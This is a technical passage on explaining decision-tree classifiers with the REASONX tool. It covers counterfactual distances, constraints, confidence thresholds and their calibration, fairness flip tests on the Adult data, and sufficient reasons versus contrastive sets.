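In 2023, State and colleagues proposed measuring distance as a weighted sum of L1, L∞ and a measure of changes in category. The 2026 version of REASONX instead offers L1 and L∞ separately. With either norm, it puts the features on a common scale by dividing each numerical change by the feature's range in the data, so that no feature can contribute more than 1. A change of category counts as 1, the same as moving a numerical feature across its entire range.

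On this scale, a capital gain of about 5,100 dollars counts as the same amount of change as working five more hours a week, because capital gains in the Adult data run from 0 to 99,999 dollars and weekly working hours from 1 to 99. State and colleagues acknowledge that a closer counterfactual is not necessarily easier to reach. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada recommend that users set the weights themselves, according to each feature's range and the perceived difficulty of changing it.

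The choice between L1 and L∞ also affects the form of the answer. When State and colleagues ran REASONX on five data sets with fully specified instances, the L1 optimum within a leaf was always a single point, while the L∞ optimum could be a region. On a credit data set with ten continuous features, the largest such region had nine dimensions, which fits the pattern in leaf D, where one feature sets the distance and the others can vary within it. L∞ was also slower, averaging 2.106 seconds for the query on surrogate trees of depth 5 that took about a quarter of a second under L1.

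### Why a strict inequality has no minimum

An applicant with an income of 40.1 and a debt of 25 gets the loan, at a distance of 5.1 from ours. Incomes of 40.01 and 40.001 reduce the distance to 5.01 and 5.001. The distances approach 5 but never reach it, because an applicant with an income of exactly 40 does not get the loan. The distances therefore have an infimum of 5, the greatest number that no distance falls below, but no minimum.

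REASONX's inf operator computes the infimum and adds the condition that the distance must equal it. In leaf D, a distance of 5 requires an income of exactly 40. This contradicts the condition income > 40, so the query would have no answer. The relax operator prevents this by replacing income > 40 with income ≥ 40 + ε, where ε is a very small positive number. The full query, in the notation used for the contrastive rules, is:

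```
inf(relax(sat(cross(inst(F, credit, refuse, 0), inst(CE, credit, grant, 0),
              {F.income = 35, F.debt = 25}))), L1(F, CE))
```

With ε = 0.01, the answer for leaf D is an income of 40.01 and a debt of 25, at a distance of 5.01. Despite its name, relax makes each region slightly smaller, so every answer still satisfies the original strict inequality. A region narrower than ε would disappear, so ε has to be small compared with the gaps between the tree's thresholds.

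A counterfactual this close to the boundary is fragile because the applicant falls back into leaf B if the bank later records the income as 39.9. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest moving all the sides of a leaf inwards by a margin the user chooses. With a margin of 2, the applicant would aim for an income of 42, at an L1 distance of 7.

When the instance is under-specified, the reported distance is the best case among all applicants who fit the description, and it may be far too low for a particular one. Suppose we know that the applicant has an income of 35 and a debt between 22 and 30. REASONX chooses the applicant's debt and the counterfactual together to minimise the distance between them. In leaf D, the counterfactual has the same debt as the applicant, whatever it is, and the distance is about 5. In leaf C, the distance is about 7, but only for an applicant with a debt of exactly 22.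 An applicant with a debt of 30 would be 15 away from leaf C.

### One answer per leaf, but not every answer

The query for our applicant returns two answers, one in leaf C and one in leaf D, each with its distance, because inf is defined to work on each alternative in a theory separately. State and colleagues show this on their artificial data by requiring feature1 and feature2 to be equal. REASONX returns the point where both are −55.5, at a normalised distance of 0.8937, and the point where both are 1004, at 0.1849. Only the second is the nearest counterfactual in the tree, so a user who wants a single answer has to compare the distances. State and colleagues prefer to leave that choice open. The applicant might have a good reason to choose leaf C, such as its higher confidence.

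Whole-number features make some answers correct but incomplete. Suppose a path to a loan requires the applicant not to rent. An applicant who rents could buy a home or live somewhere rent-free, and each change counts as 1. The contrastive rule allows either, but the minimised answer contains only one. It might be "own", which is little help to someone who cannot afford to buy but could move in with relatives.

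State and colleagues give an example in which x and y must each be 0 or 1 and the solver minimises their difference z. REASONX returns only x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0, although x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0 is equally good. (The paper prints z = 1 for the second solution, but the difference is 0.) Listing every solution could take extremely long because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A user can exclude the reported value, for example with CE.housing ≠ own, and ask again.

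### Constraints on what may change

Users can make a feature immutable, let it move in only one direction, or link it to other features. On the credit tree, these constraints affect the nearest counterfactual differently.

| Constraint on the debt | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|
| Immutable: CE.debt = F.debt | Leaf C drops out, and leaf D stays at an L1 distance of 5 |
| One-directional: CE.debt ≤ F.debt | The L1 answers stay the same, but the L∞ segment in leaf D now ends at a debt of 25 instead of 30 |
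| Linked: CE.debt = 25 + 2 × (CE.income − 35) | Leaf C drops out, and the nearest point in leaf D has income 40 and debt 35, at an L1 distance of 15 |

Adding a constraint can never bring the nearest counterfactual closer, because it only removes options. How much the distance grows depends on the tree. In Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's tests of a single-feature tree on the Adult data, the average L1 distance was 2.05 without constraints and 2.07 with race and sex fixed. Fixing marital status as well raised it to 2.85. In their encoding, changing a category adds 2 to the distance, so most of the unconstrained counterfactuals probably changed a single category, and the increase to 2.85 suggests that it was often marital status.

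Leaving out an obvious constraint can make the counterfactual useless. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada looked for a counterfactual for a 25-year-old machine operator whom an oblique tree predicted to earn less than 50,000 dollars. With no constraints, the nearest one changed his race, changed his native country from the United States to Peru and added a capital loss of 1 dollar. When they fixed race, sex and native country, the nearest one gave him a vocational degree, a marriage to a member of the armed forces and one hour less of work a week. When they also fixed education, marital status and family relationship, it gave him a federal job in the armed forces with tiny capital gains and losses. Each answer was optimal for its constraints, so the user has to specify which features, such as native country, a person cannot change.

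REASONX accepts only linear constraints, which excludes some natural relationships between features. For example, a yearly interest payment equals the debt multiplied by the interest rate. This is linear if the rate is fixed, but not if the applicant could change both.

Even a counterfactual that respects every constraint may not resemble real members of the desired class. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada point out that the same optimisation problem is used to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs with a barely visible change that makes a model give a wrong answer. In their tests on images of handwritten digits, the nearest counterfactual looked almost identical to the original digit. They also tried choosing the nearest real image that the tree assigned to the desired class. These images were recognisable, but the average squared L2 distance rose from 0.63 to 53.50. On German credit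 data, no real case met the constraints once they had fixed two features.

### Choosing several different counterfactuals

An applicant may want more than one option. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest returning the best point of every leaf with the desired class, nearest first. They expect these points to differ markedly because the leaves usually lie far apart, but neighbouring leaves can give similar points. For an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 20.5, the best points in leaves C and D have the same income, and their debts differ by only 0.5.

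REASONX has a formula that rewards differences directly. From a pool of counterfactuals, it selects a set S with the lowest value of:

```
λ × (average distance from the applicant to the members of S)
  − (average distance between the members of S)
```

The second average runs over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. The number λ sets how much closeness matters relative to variety. DiCE balances the same two aims, but every counterfactual in REASONX's pool already has the desired class.

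Suppose the pool for our applicant contains three points, all with an income of 40, and we want to select two under L1.

| Selected debts | Average distance from the applicant | Average distance within the pair | Value with λ = 0.5 | Value with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 24 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 10.5 |
| 25 and 20 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 24 and 20 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

With λ = 0.5, the formula selects the debts of 25 and 20, which give the applicant two distinct options, one in each leaf. With λ = 2, it selects 25 and 24, which are practically the same advice. The two pairs tie at λ = 1.

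State and colleagues tested the formula on 50 instances of the Adult data, selecting three counterfactuals for each with λ = 0.5. The resulting values were spread much more widely than when they selected for closeness alone, and a statistical test confirmed that the two distributions differed. The extra term therefore affects the selection, as its design makes likely, but the result doesn't show that people find the more varied sets more useful.

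### Decisions that flip with age, sex or race

Constraints on changes can also help examine the model itself. State and colleagues hold every feature fixed except age, sex or race, or a pair of these, and check whether any contrastive rule remains. If one does, changing the sensitive features alone can reverse the prediction. The query only has to establish whether a solution exists, so it doesn't need a distance.

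They ran the test on 1,000 instances of the Adult data, with trees of depth 3 to 5. They repeated it with surrogate trees for a model trained with XGBoost, a widely used method for building tree ensembles. The table gives the share of instances whose prediction could flip.

| Tree | Depth | Age only | Sex only | Age and sex | Race only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 3 | 4.3% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
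| The model itself | 4 | 8.1% | 11.5% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| The model itself | 5 | 9.5% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| Surrogate | 3 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Surrogate | 4 | 3.9% | 5.2% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Surrogate | 5 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.1% | 0.0% |

Testing one feature at a time would miss some cases. In the surrogate of depth 3, changing age alone flips 5.1% of the predictions and changing sex alone flips 6.9%, for a combined total of at most 12.0%. When both can change, 13.2% flip, so at least 1.2% of the predictions flip only if both features change.

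Changing sex alone never flips a prediction in the tree of depth 3, but it flips 11.5% of predictions in the tree of depth 4. Finding no flips in a shallow tree therefore does not rule them out in a deeper tree trained on the same data. The surrogate figures are exact for the surrogate trees but are only indirect evidence about the XGBoost model.

State and colleagues treat a flip as prima facie evidence of discrimination that calls for further investigation. The percentages combine flips in both directions, so they do not show which group the model disadvantages. The test also does not account for proxies, which are features correlated with a sensitive one. A tree that never used race could still treat racial groups differently through occupation or education, and its test result for race would be 0%.

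## What does a minimum-confidence threshold change?

The queries on the credit tree have so far had a minimum confidence of 0, so the solver treated leaf D, where officers granted 60% of the loans, the same as leaf C, where they granted 90%. A minimum-confidence threshold above 0.60 removes leaf D from the search but leaves the tree unchanged. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 25 still falls in leaf D and gets the loan, but with a threshold of 0.8 the solver no longer returns leaf D as a way to get one.

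### Where the threshold acts

The Prolog program of State and colleagues fetches a path with the requested class and compares the confidence stored in the path's fact with the threshold, which is the last argument of `inst`. If the confidence is below the threshold, the program moves on to the next path. A leaf whose confidence equals the threshold passes. This check happens before `cross` combines paths and `sat` tests them, so the excluded leaves never reach the solver.

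The factual and the contrastive side can have different thresholds:

```
sat(cross(inst(F, credit, refuse, 0.9), inst(CE, credit, grant, 0.8),
          {F.income = 35, F.debt = 25}))
```

Here the factual threshold of 0.9 keeps leaf B and the contrastive threshold of 0.8 keeps leaf C, which leaves one combination. A factual threshold of 0.96 would exclude leaf B, and the whole query would have no answer, even though the tree still has paths to a loan. Someone who wants only a counterfactual is therefore better off leaving the factual threshold at 0.

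With two classes, the predicted class always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 or less has no effect.

### Why answers can only disappear

Let L(p) be the set of leaves that have the desired class and a confidence of at least p, and let d(p) be the distance to the nearest counterfactual in those leaves. If q is a higher threshold than p, every leaf in L(q) is also in L(p). The user's constraints are the same in both cases, so every answer at q is also an answer at p. The smallest distance in a set cannot fall when the set loses members:

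```
q > p   implies   L(q) ⊆ L(p)   implies   d(q) ≥ d(p)
```

If L(q) contains no leaf that satisfies the constraints, d(q) counts as infinite. For our applicant, with the L1 distance and a value just past a boundary again treated as on it, the result is:

| Contrastive threshold | Leaves that remain | Nearest counterfactual | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C and D | income 40, debt 25 (leaf D) | 5 |
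| 0.8 | C | income 40, debt 20 (leaf C) | 10 |
| 0.95 | none | no answer | none |

The distance changes only when the threshold passes a leaf's confidence. For this tree, every threshold above 0.60 and up to 0.90 gives a distance of 10, so choosing 0.75 or 0.85 makes no difference. A user can list the confidence and distance of each leaf once and read off the result for every threshold.

Raising the threshold doesn't always move the nearest counterfactual further away. Under L∞, leaves C and D are both at a distance of 5, so when a threshold of 0.8 rules out D, the applicant can still use C at the same distance. But if the debt cannot change, D is the only leaf that gives the applicant a loan, and the same threshold leaves no counterfactual.

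The proof concerns one applicant. An average over many applicants can move in either direction, because a threshold also changes who gets an answer.

### Thresholds of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 on the Adult data

State and colleagues measured how a minimum-confidence threshold affected factual rules for 100 test instances of the Adult data. The trees were surrogates for an XGBoost model, so confidence measures agreement with that model. "Precision" is the rule's own confidence.

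| Depth | Threshold | Share of instances answered | Mean precision | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.964 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.974 | 0.645 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.979 | 0.694 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.973 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.980 | 0.627 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.982 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.967 | 0.511 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.985 | 0.567 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.988 | 0.602 |

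The mean precision in this table rises with the threshold because the instances with the least certain rules drop out, not because any rule becomes more precise. A fully specified instance fits only one leaf, so REASONX returns either that leaf's rule or nothing. If every run used the same 100 instances, the rules for the five that lost their answer when the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90 at depth 3 had a mean precision of about 0.81.

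Mean coverage rises for the same reason, as State and colleagues point out. The five lost instances had rules that covered only about 3% of cases each, far below the average of 61%. (Anchors, which can change a rule to meet the threshold, showed falling coverage at the same settings.)

The credit tree behaves the same way. Suppose 500 applicants, distributed like the training cases, ask for their factual rules. With no threshold, all get one, and the mean coverage is 0.30. At 0.8, only the 350 applicants in leaves B and C get a rule, and the mean coverage is 0.36. At 0.95, only the 200 in leaf B get one, and the mean coverage is 0.40. The rules themselves do not change. In a tree whose largest leaf was also its least certain, mean coverage would fall instead.

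The threshold causes only some of the missing answers. The depth-3 surrogate predicts a different class from the XGBoost model in about 8% of cases. In those cases, an instance declared with the XGBoost model's class has no factual rule at any threshold. These cases would account for a little under half of the 19 unanswered instances at a threshold of 0.80.

Deeper trees answered more instances at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, the share of instances answered rose from 0.70 at depth 3 to 0.76 at depth 5, while the average rule grew from about three conditions to four. Further splits divide a mixed leaf into purer ones, some of which meet the threshold. It is less clear that the higher confidence of these purer leaves is justified.

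### Certain about the tree, unsure about the loan

A counterfactual in leaf D is certain to change the tree's prediction, but officers refused 40% of the training applicants in that leaf. For such a counterfactual, REASONX can print a fidelity of 1 and a confidence of 0.60.

Which number matters to the applicant depends on who or what makes the decision. If the bank applies the tree automatically, an applicant who reaches leaf D gets the loan, and a threshold of 0.8 would only hide the easier way to get it. If officers decide and the tree predicts what they will do, the applicant should expect about a 60% chance of getting it. If the tree is a surrogate for another model, a threshold helps avoid counterfactuals that fail on that model.

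Even as an estimate of what officers do, a leaf's confidence is an average over everyone in the leaf. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses the term grouping loss for the error that arises when cases with different true probabilities receive the same estimate. This error matters especially for nearest counterfactuals, which usually lie on the edge of a leaf. Suppose that 50 of the 150 training cases in leaf C had incomes between 40 and 45, and that officers granted 38 of those loans and 97 of the other 100. The leaf's confidence is 0.90, so it passes a threshold of 0.8, but the solver then picks a point near the edge, where the approval rate is only 0.76. Moving the counterfactual further inside the leaf may reduce this problem more than raising the threshold would.

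### Nine out of ten

A leaf where 9 of 10 training cases have the predicted class shows a confidence of 0.90, and so does leaf C, with 135 of 150. The evidence is much weaker for the smaller leaf. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a sample, makes the difference visible. For a share s among n cases, its lower limit is:

```
( s + z²/2n − z × √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) )  /  ( 1 + z²/n )
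```

The formula for the upper limit has a plus sign before the square root, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.98 for the small leaf and from 0.84 to 0.94 for leaf C. For leaf D it runs from 0.46 to 0.72, so officers may grant fewer than half of these loans.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) instead describes the uncertainty with a probability distribution for the true rate. If every rate is equally likely before seeing the data, and k of n cases have the class, the true rate follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. The probability that the true rate exceeds the threshold of 0.8 is then about 68% for the leaf with 9 of 10 cases and above 99% for leaf C.

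Deep trees have many small leaves, and the learning algorithm looks for splits that make them pure. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite earlier work by Zadrozny and Elkan, which found that the search for purity pushes confidence estimates towards 0 and 1 and that small leaves make them unstable. Suppose the true rate of the more common class in some part of the data is 0.8. A leaf with five cases from that part will contain only that class about 33% of the time. Its confidence is then 1.0, which passes any threshold.

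Shaker and Hüllermeier illustrate the trade-off with a small example with known true probabilities. They measure loss by the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimated probabilities and the outcome. Calibration loss comes from the gap between an estimated probability and the true average among all cases given that estimate.

| Tree | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Total expected loss |
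|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| One split | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.38 |
| Splits until every leaf is pure | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The totals include about 0.35 that no tree could avoid. One split improves the estimates, but splitting until every leaf is pure makes them worse than they would be with no tree. In a separate test with random forests on synthetic data, a depth of 4 gave better-calibrated probabilities than a depth of 2 or 8.

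Even if a tree is well calibrated overall, a minimum-confidence threshold can admit leaves whose true rates fall below it. Calibration only requires the predicted probability to match the true rate on average across all leaves with that prediction. If two equally large leaves both have a predicted probability of 0.90 and their true rates are 0.80 and 1.00, the tree is calibrated at 0.90, but a threshold of 0.90 wrongly admits the leaf with the true rate of 0.80.

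*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) compared stated probabilities with outcomes in cases held out from training. Across 23 data sets, single trees classified almost as well as random forests, but their average log-loss was 1.68, against 0.30 for the forests. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. In Obregon's calculation, a wrong prediction has a log-loss of about 34.5 if its stated probability was 1.0 and 2.3 if it was 0.9, so a few pure leaves that predict wrongly can dominate the average.

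Obregon also examined RuleCOSI+, a method that condenses a tree ensemble into a short list of rules. It assigns each rule a probability equal to the share of the rule's training cases that it classified correctly. More than 70% of the rules had a probability of exactly 1.0. Among rules that applied to fewer than ten held-out cases, the probability was too high by about 0.19 for random forests and 0.21 for gradient boosting, another kind of tree ensemble. Obregon suggests that a search for the rules with the best training results tends to keep lucky ones, though the experiment did not isolate this selection effect.

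### Correcting the estimates

The simplest correction, due to Laplace, adds one imaginary case of each class to the leaf. With two classes, if k of the leaf's n cases belong to a class, the corrected confidence for that class is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is also the mean of the Beta distribution above. The table compares this estimate with the lower Wilson limit for the credit tree and two small invented leaves.

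| Leaf | Training cases with the class | Confidence | Laplace estimate | Lower Wilson limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 100 | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.604 |
| B | 190 of 200 | 0.950 | 0.946 | 0.910 |
| C | 135 of 150 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.842 |
| D | 30 of 50 | 0.600 | 0.596 | 0.462 |
| Small, mixed | 9 of 10 | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.596 |
| Small, pure | 5 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.566 |

The pure leaf with five cases ranks first by raw confidence, but either correction puts it below leaf C. The Laplace estimate barely changes the large leaves, though leaf C passes a threshold of 0.9 before the correction and fails after it. The Wilson limit is stricter, and a pure leaf needs 16 cases to reach a lower limit of 0.8 and 73 to reach 0.95.

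Other methods replace the imaginary cases with information from the model. *RCProb*, Obregon's extension of RuleCOSI+, pulls the estimates for rules with few cases towards the original ensemble's probabilities. The median reduction in log-loss was 72% for random forests and 63% for gradient boosting. For rules with fewer than ten held-out cases, the average overstatement fell to 0.13, which is still large.

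One of Obregon's examples shows how this affects a threshold. The data record whether a freezing treatment for warts worked in 90 patients. With raw frequencies, all six rules for one split of the data had a probability of 1.000, so no threshold could separate them. *RCProb* produced four rules, with probabilities from 0.875 to 0.958. If a clinic sought a second opinion whenever the probability was below 0.90, it would do so for only one rule, which was right for 8 of 10 held-out patients. The counts are very small and Obregon chose the case as an illustration, but a threshold is clearly not useful when almost every rule has the same probability.

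*Hierarchical Shrinkage* (2022) replaces a leaf's average with a weighted average over the leaf and all the nodes above it. For leaf D, this would combine 0.60 with the loan rates among all training cases with incomes above 40 (0.825) and among all 500 cases (0.41). With enough weight on 0.825, leaf D's estimate would rise, whereas the Laplace correction can only pull it towards 0.5.

The evidence on these corrections is mixed. Shaker and Hüllermeier found that Laplace's correction improved the log-loss and calibration of random forests. *Combining Predictions under Uncertainty* (2022), which combined trees with randomly chosen splits, found that the correction made predictions worse, especially with small leaves, while confidence bounds helped slightly with medium and large leaves. These results concern the combined prediction of many trees, where errors in individual leaves can cancel out.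 That can't happen when a threshold is applied to a single tree, so the case for correcting small leaves is probably stronger there.

*Decision Tree Induction Systems* (2013) notes that Laplace's rule is not appropriate at the nodes of a tree, because the learning algorithm chose the splits to fit the same cases that the rule counts. The objection applies equally to the Wilson interval. The cleanest remedy is to run held-out cases through the finished tree and count again in each leaf, which leaves fewer cases for training.

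Temperature scaling, by contrast, fits one parameter on held-out data to make all the stated probabilities more or less extreme. In a test on six data sets, Obregon found that it cut the log-loss of single trees from 1.60 to 0.32 without changing any predicted class. With two classes, though, it preserves the order of the leaves, so it only has the same effect as choosing a different threshold. A pure leaf with five cases still ranks above leaf C.

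REASONX only compares a stored number with the threshold, so a developer could store the Laplace estimate or the lower Wilson limit in each fact without changing the solver or the rest of the program.

### Choosing a threshold

No single threshold suits every purpose. When human officers decide on the loan, an applicant choosing between leaves C and D weighs effort against the chance of approval. Leaf C requires 5 more units of change and adds 0.30 to the estimated chance of a loan. If every unit takes the same effort, leaf C is the better choice only when the loan is worth more than about 17 units of effort (5/0.30) to the applicant. A threshold of 0.8 selects leaf C for everyone. Showing both leaves, with their distances and confidences, lets applicants decide for themselves.

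The two classes may also need different thresholds. In the Adult data, about 76% of people earn at most $50,000, so a leaf that predicts the lower income can reach 0.80 confidence with a share of low earners only slightly above the overall rate. A leaf that predicts the higher income needs a share of high earners more than three times the overall rate of 24%. Using the same threshold for both classes can therefore remove many counterfactuals for people with low predicted incomes but few for people with high predicted incomes.

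Someone who tests a model for discrimination should set both thresholds to 0. If changing only the applicant's sex moves the case into a leaf with a confidence of 0.55, the model's decision still flips. A threshold can only lower the share of flips that the test finds.

### When there is no answer

At a contrastive threshold of 0.95, the query for our applicant has no answer. This proves that no leaf with a confidence of at least 0.95 leads to a loan. A person who sees only REASONX's message, "No answer", could easily think the tree would refuse the applicant no matter what changed, which the result does not prove.

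State and colleagues note that a factual rule may be missing because the threshold is too high or because the declared class differs from the tree's prediction. A counterfactual may also be missing because of the user's own constraints. Setting both thresholds to 0 and repeating the query shows whether they are responsible. If answers appear, the user can see the highest confidence available. Our applicant would learn that leaf C has a confidence of 0.90 at a distance of 10. If there is still no answer, the user can check the declared class and the constraints next.

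Sometimes two conditions together rule out every counterfactual, even though each alone would leave one. Suppose the applicant cannot change the debt and asks for a confidence of at least 0.8. The fixed debt rules out leaf C, and the threshold rules out leaf D. The applicant could keep the debt and accept a confidence of 0.60, at a distance of 5, or reduce the debt and reach 0.90, at a distance of 10. A good explanation would present both options, because only the applicant knows which condition they can relax.

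A similar problem arises when a user asks for an exact output. The survey *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that a tree can output only the values stored in its leaves, so the requested value may not exist, and suggests accepting an interval. In the credit tree, no leaf has an estimated probability of exactly 0.80, but leaf C's is between 0.80 and 1. For the class "grant", asking for that interval is the same as setting a minimum confidence of 0.8.

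## Does the path contain more conditions than the decision needs?

The factual rule for our applicant, who has an income of 35 and a debt of 25, contains two conditions, income ≤ 40 and debt > 10. But the credit tree predicts refusal for everyone with an income of at most 40, so income alone determines the decision. Paying the debt down to 10 would only move the applicant from leaf B to leaf A, where the tree also predicts refusal, but an applicant who reads the full rule could easily conclude that it would help.

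### Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets

A set of features is sufficient if its values fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is a minimal such set. For our applicant, income and debt together are sufficient but not minimal, and income is the only sufficient reason.

The counterpart is a contrastive set, a minimal set of features that we can change to flip the class while keeping all others the same. Our applicant's only contrastive set is also income. An income of 45 with the same debt leads to leaf D and a loan, but changing debt alone never leads to a loan. Contrastive sets don't include the new values, but they are closely related to counterfactuals. If distance is the number of changed features, the nearest counterfactual changes exactly the features in a smallest contrastive set, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal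 Explanations*.

An instance can have several of each. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses a small tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids by four yes-or-no features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth. The path for an orchid with all four features tests each of them.

| Sufficient reasons | Contrastive sets |
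|---|---|
| fragrant, sympodial | sympodial |
| leaves, large, sympodial | fragrant, leaves |
| | fragrant, large |

Every sufficient reason in the table shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. Otherwise, we could change the class without changing the features that are supposed to guarantee it. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive set, and the same holds with the roles reversed, so an algorithm can compute either list from the other.

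### How common redundant conditions are

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if it tests at least one feature that the prediction doesn't need. By this definition, all four paths of the credit tree are redundant. REASONX's rule shortening does not remove the condition debt > 10, because income ≤ 40 does not imply it. One has to look at the neighbouring leaf A to see that debt makes no difference to the class.

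For some decisions, every correct tree has a path with redundant conditions. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if an applicant has at least one of ten warning signs. A correct tree has to check all ten signs before it can grant a loan, so it has a path where the first nine signs are absent and the last one is present. That path has ten conditions, but the last one is enough for the refusal. Changing the order of the tests only changes which sign comes last. Izza and colleagues prove this for any number of signs, so even in the smallest possible tree, a path can be any number of times longer than a sufficient reason.

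They also measured redundancy in trees trained on 67 public data sets with IAI, a tool designed to produce interpretable trees, and the older tool ITI.

| Tool | Average share of paths that are redundant | Average share of the feature space they cover | Average time to remove the redundancy from a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAI (depth at most 6) | 32.1% | 20.1% | 0.06 seconds |
| ITI | 46.9% | 37.7% | 0.29 seconds |

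The feature space contains every possible combination of values, including many that no real person has, so the share of actual cases with a redundant path may be quite different.

Carefully built trees also contain redundant paths. Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and every one has at least one redundant path. In one, from a medical application, 65% of the 20 paths are redundant. In four trees from the tools OSDT and GOSDT, which search for the best tree of limited size, between 55% and 75% of the paths are redundant. One path in a tree for tic-tac-toe tests five squares, although two of them are enough to determine the prediction.

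The gap is larger in deep trees. In a tree of depth 48 for thyroid data, a path of length 40 had sufficient reasons with five or six features. These figures probably overstate the redundancy, because a long path often tests the same feature several times and a reason counts each feature once.

### Dropping features one at a time

Finding one sufficient reason takes only a simple loop. Izza and colleagues start with the features on the path and try to do without each in turn:

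```
keep = the features tested on the path
for each feature i on the path:
    remove i from keep
    if some leaf with another class is now reachable:
        put i back
```

The algorithm walks down the tree to check what is reachable. At a split on a feature in `keep`, it follows only branches compatible with the path's conditions. At any other split, it follows both branches.

On our applicant's path, the algorithm might remove debt first. It then goes left at the income split and both ways at the debt split, reaching leaves A and B. Both predict refusal, so debt stays out. When it removes income as well, it also reaches leaves C and D, which predict a loan, so it puts income back. Only income remains, and its condition on the path is income ≤ 40. This condition is more useful than "income = 35", which would also be a correct reason but covers far fewer people.

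One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If the algorithm could not remove a feature when `keep` was larger, it cannot remove it later. The total work is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features.

The order in which we try to remove features affects which reason we get. For the orchid, trying to remove "fragrant" first gives the reason with three features, while trying "leaves" and then "large" gives the one with two. Both reasons are minimal, but only the one with two features is the smallest.

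Starting from the path also leaves out reasons that use features the path doesn't test. In the tic-tac-toe tree, one path tests the centre and the two left corners, but the left corners alone are enough for the prediction. For some boards on that path, the two right corners, which the path doesn't test, would also be enough. Izza and colleagues leave such reasons aside because they explain little about why the other boards on that path get the same prediction.

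### Same class, different confidence

A sufficient reason guarantees the same class as the full path, but not the same confidence. Without the debt condition, our applicant's rule covers both leaf A and leaf B, where officers refused a combined 260 of 300 training cases.

| Leaf | Confidence of the full path | Rule without the debt condition | Confidence of the shorter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | income ≤ 40, refuse | 0.867 |
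| B | 0.95 | income ≤ 40, refuse | 0.867 |
| C | 0.90 | income > 40, grant | 0.825 |
| D | 0.60 | income > 40, grant | 0.825 |

For our applicant in leaf B, dropping the debt condition lowers the rule's confidence from 0.95 to 0.867. With a minimum confidence of 0.9, only the full rule passes, so the debt condition is no longer redundant.

Officers granted only 60% of the loans in leaf D, so the full path to that leaf fails a threshold of 0.8. The shorter rule passes because it pools leaf D with the larger and more certain leaf C. Shortening a rule before applying the threshold can therefore let in cases that the threshold was meant to exclude.

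To avoid this, we can treat every leaf below the threshold in the loop above as if it had another class, and start only from a path whose leaf meets the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, removing debt from our applicant's rule makes leaf A reachable, and its confidence of 0.70 is too low, so we put debt back. With a threshold of 0.7, leaf A meets the threshold and we can leave debt out. The loop still needs only one pass, because keeping more features can never make more leaves reachable.

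### What is easy and what is hard

State and colleagues argue against sufficient reasons partly because computing them is "generally intractable". For an ordinary tree, some tasks are intractable, but finding one sufficient reason is not. The table assumes a single tree in which each split tests one feature. "Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the tree and the instance.

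| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find one sufficient reason | Polynomial time |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard |
| List all sufficient reasons | There can be exponentially many |
| List all contrastive sets, including the smallest | Polynomial time |
| Find the features that appear in every reason, or in at least one | Polynomial time |

Contrastive sets are easy to compute because each leaf with another class yields at most one set. For each such leaf, an algorithm lists the features whose current values violate the path to it, then discards any list that contains a shorter one. For our applicant, leaf C gives income and debt, and leaf D gives income alone, so the algorithm discards the first list and keeps the second.

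Sufficient reasons combine features from several of these lists, so there can be a huge number of them. Audemard and colleagues found an image of a handwritten digit with 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some of which had few pixels in common. They trained trees on 90 data sets without limiting the depth, and reported details for 12 of the larger ones.

| Data set | Average nodes per tree | Median number of sufficient reasons | Median number of contrastive sets |
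|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 1,230 | 16 | 13 |
| Spambase | 536 | 15,712 | 50 |
| Recidivism | 13,829 | 10,387 | 54 |
| Lending loan | 2,610 | about 459 trillion | 157 |

With so many reasons, showing just one can be misleading, since another might involve largely different features. Audemard and colleagues suggest reporting the share of reasons in which each feature appears. For the orchid, this share is 1 for sympodial growth and 1/2 for each of the other three features. Computing the shares can take very long in the worst case, but on 87 of the 90 data sets the median time was at most one second.

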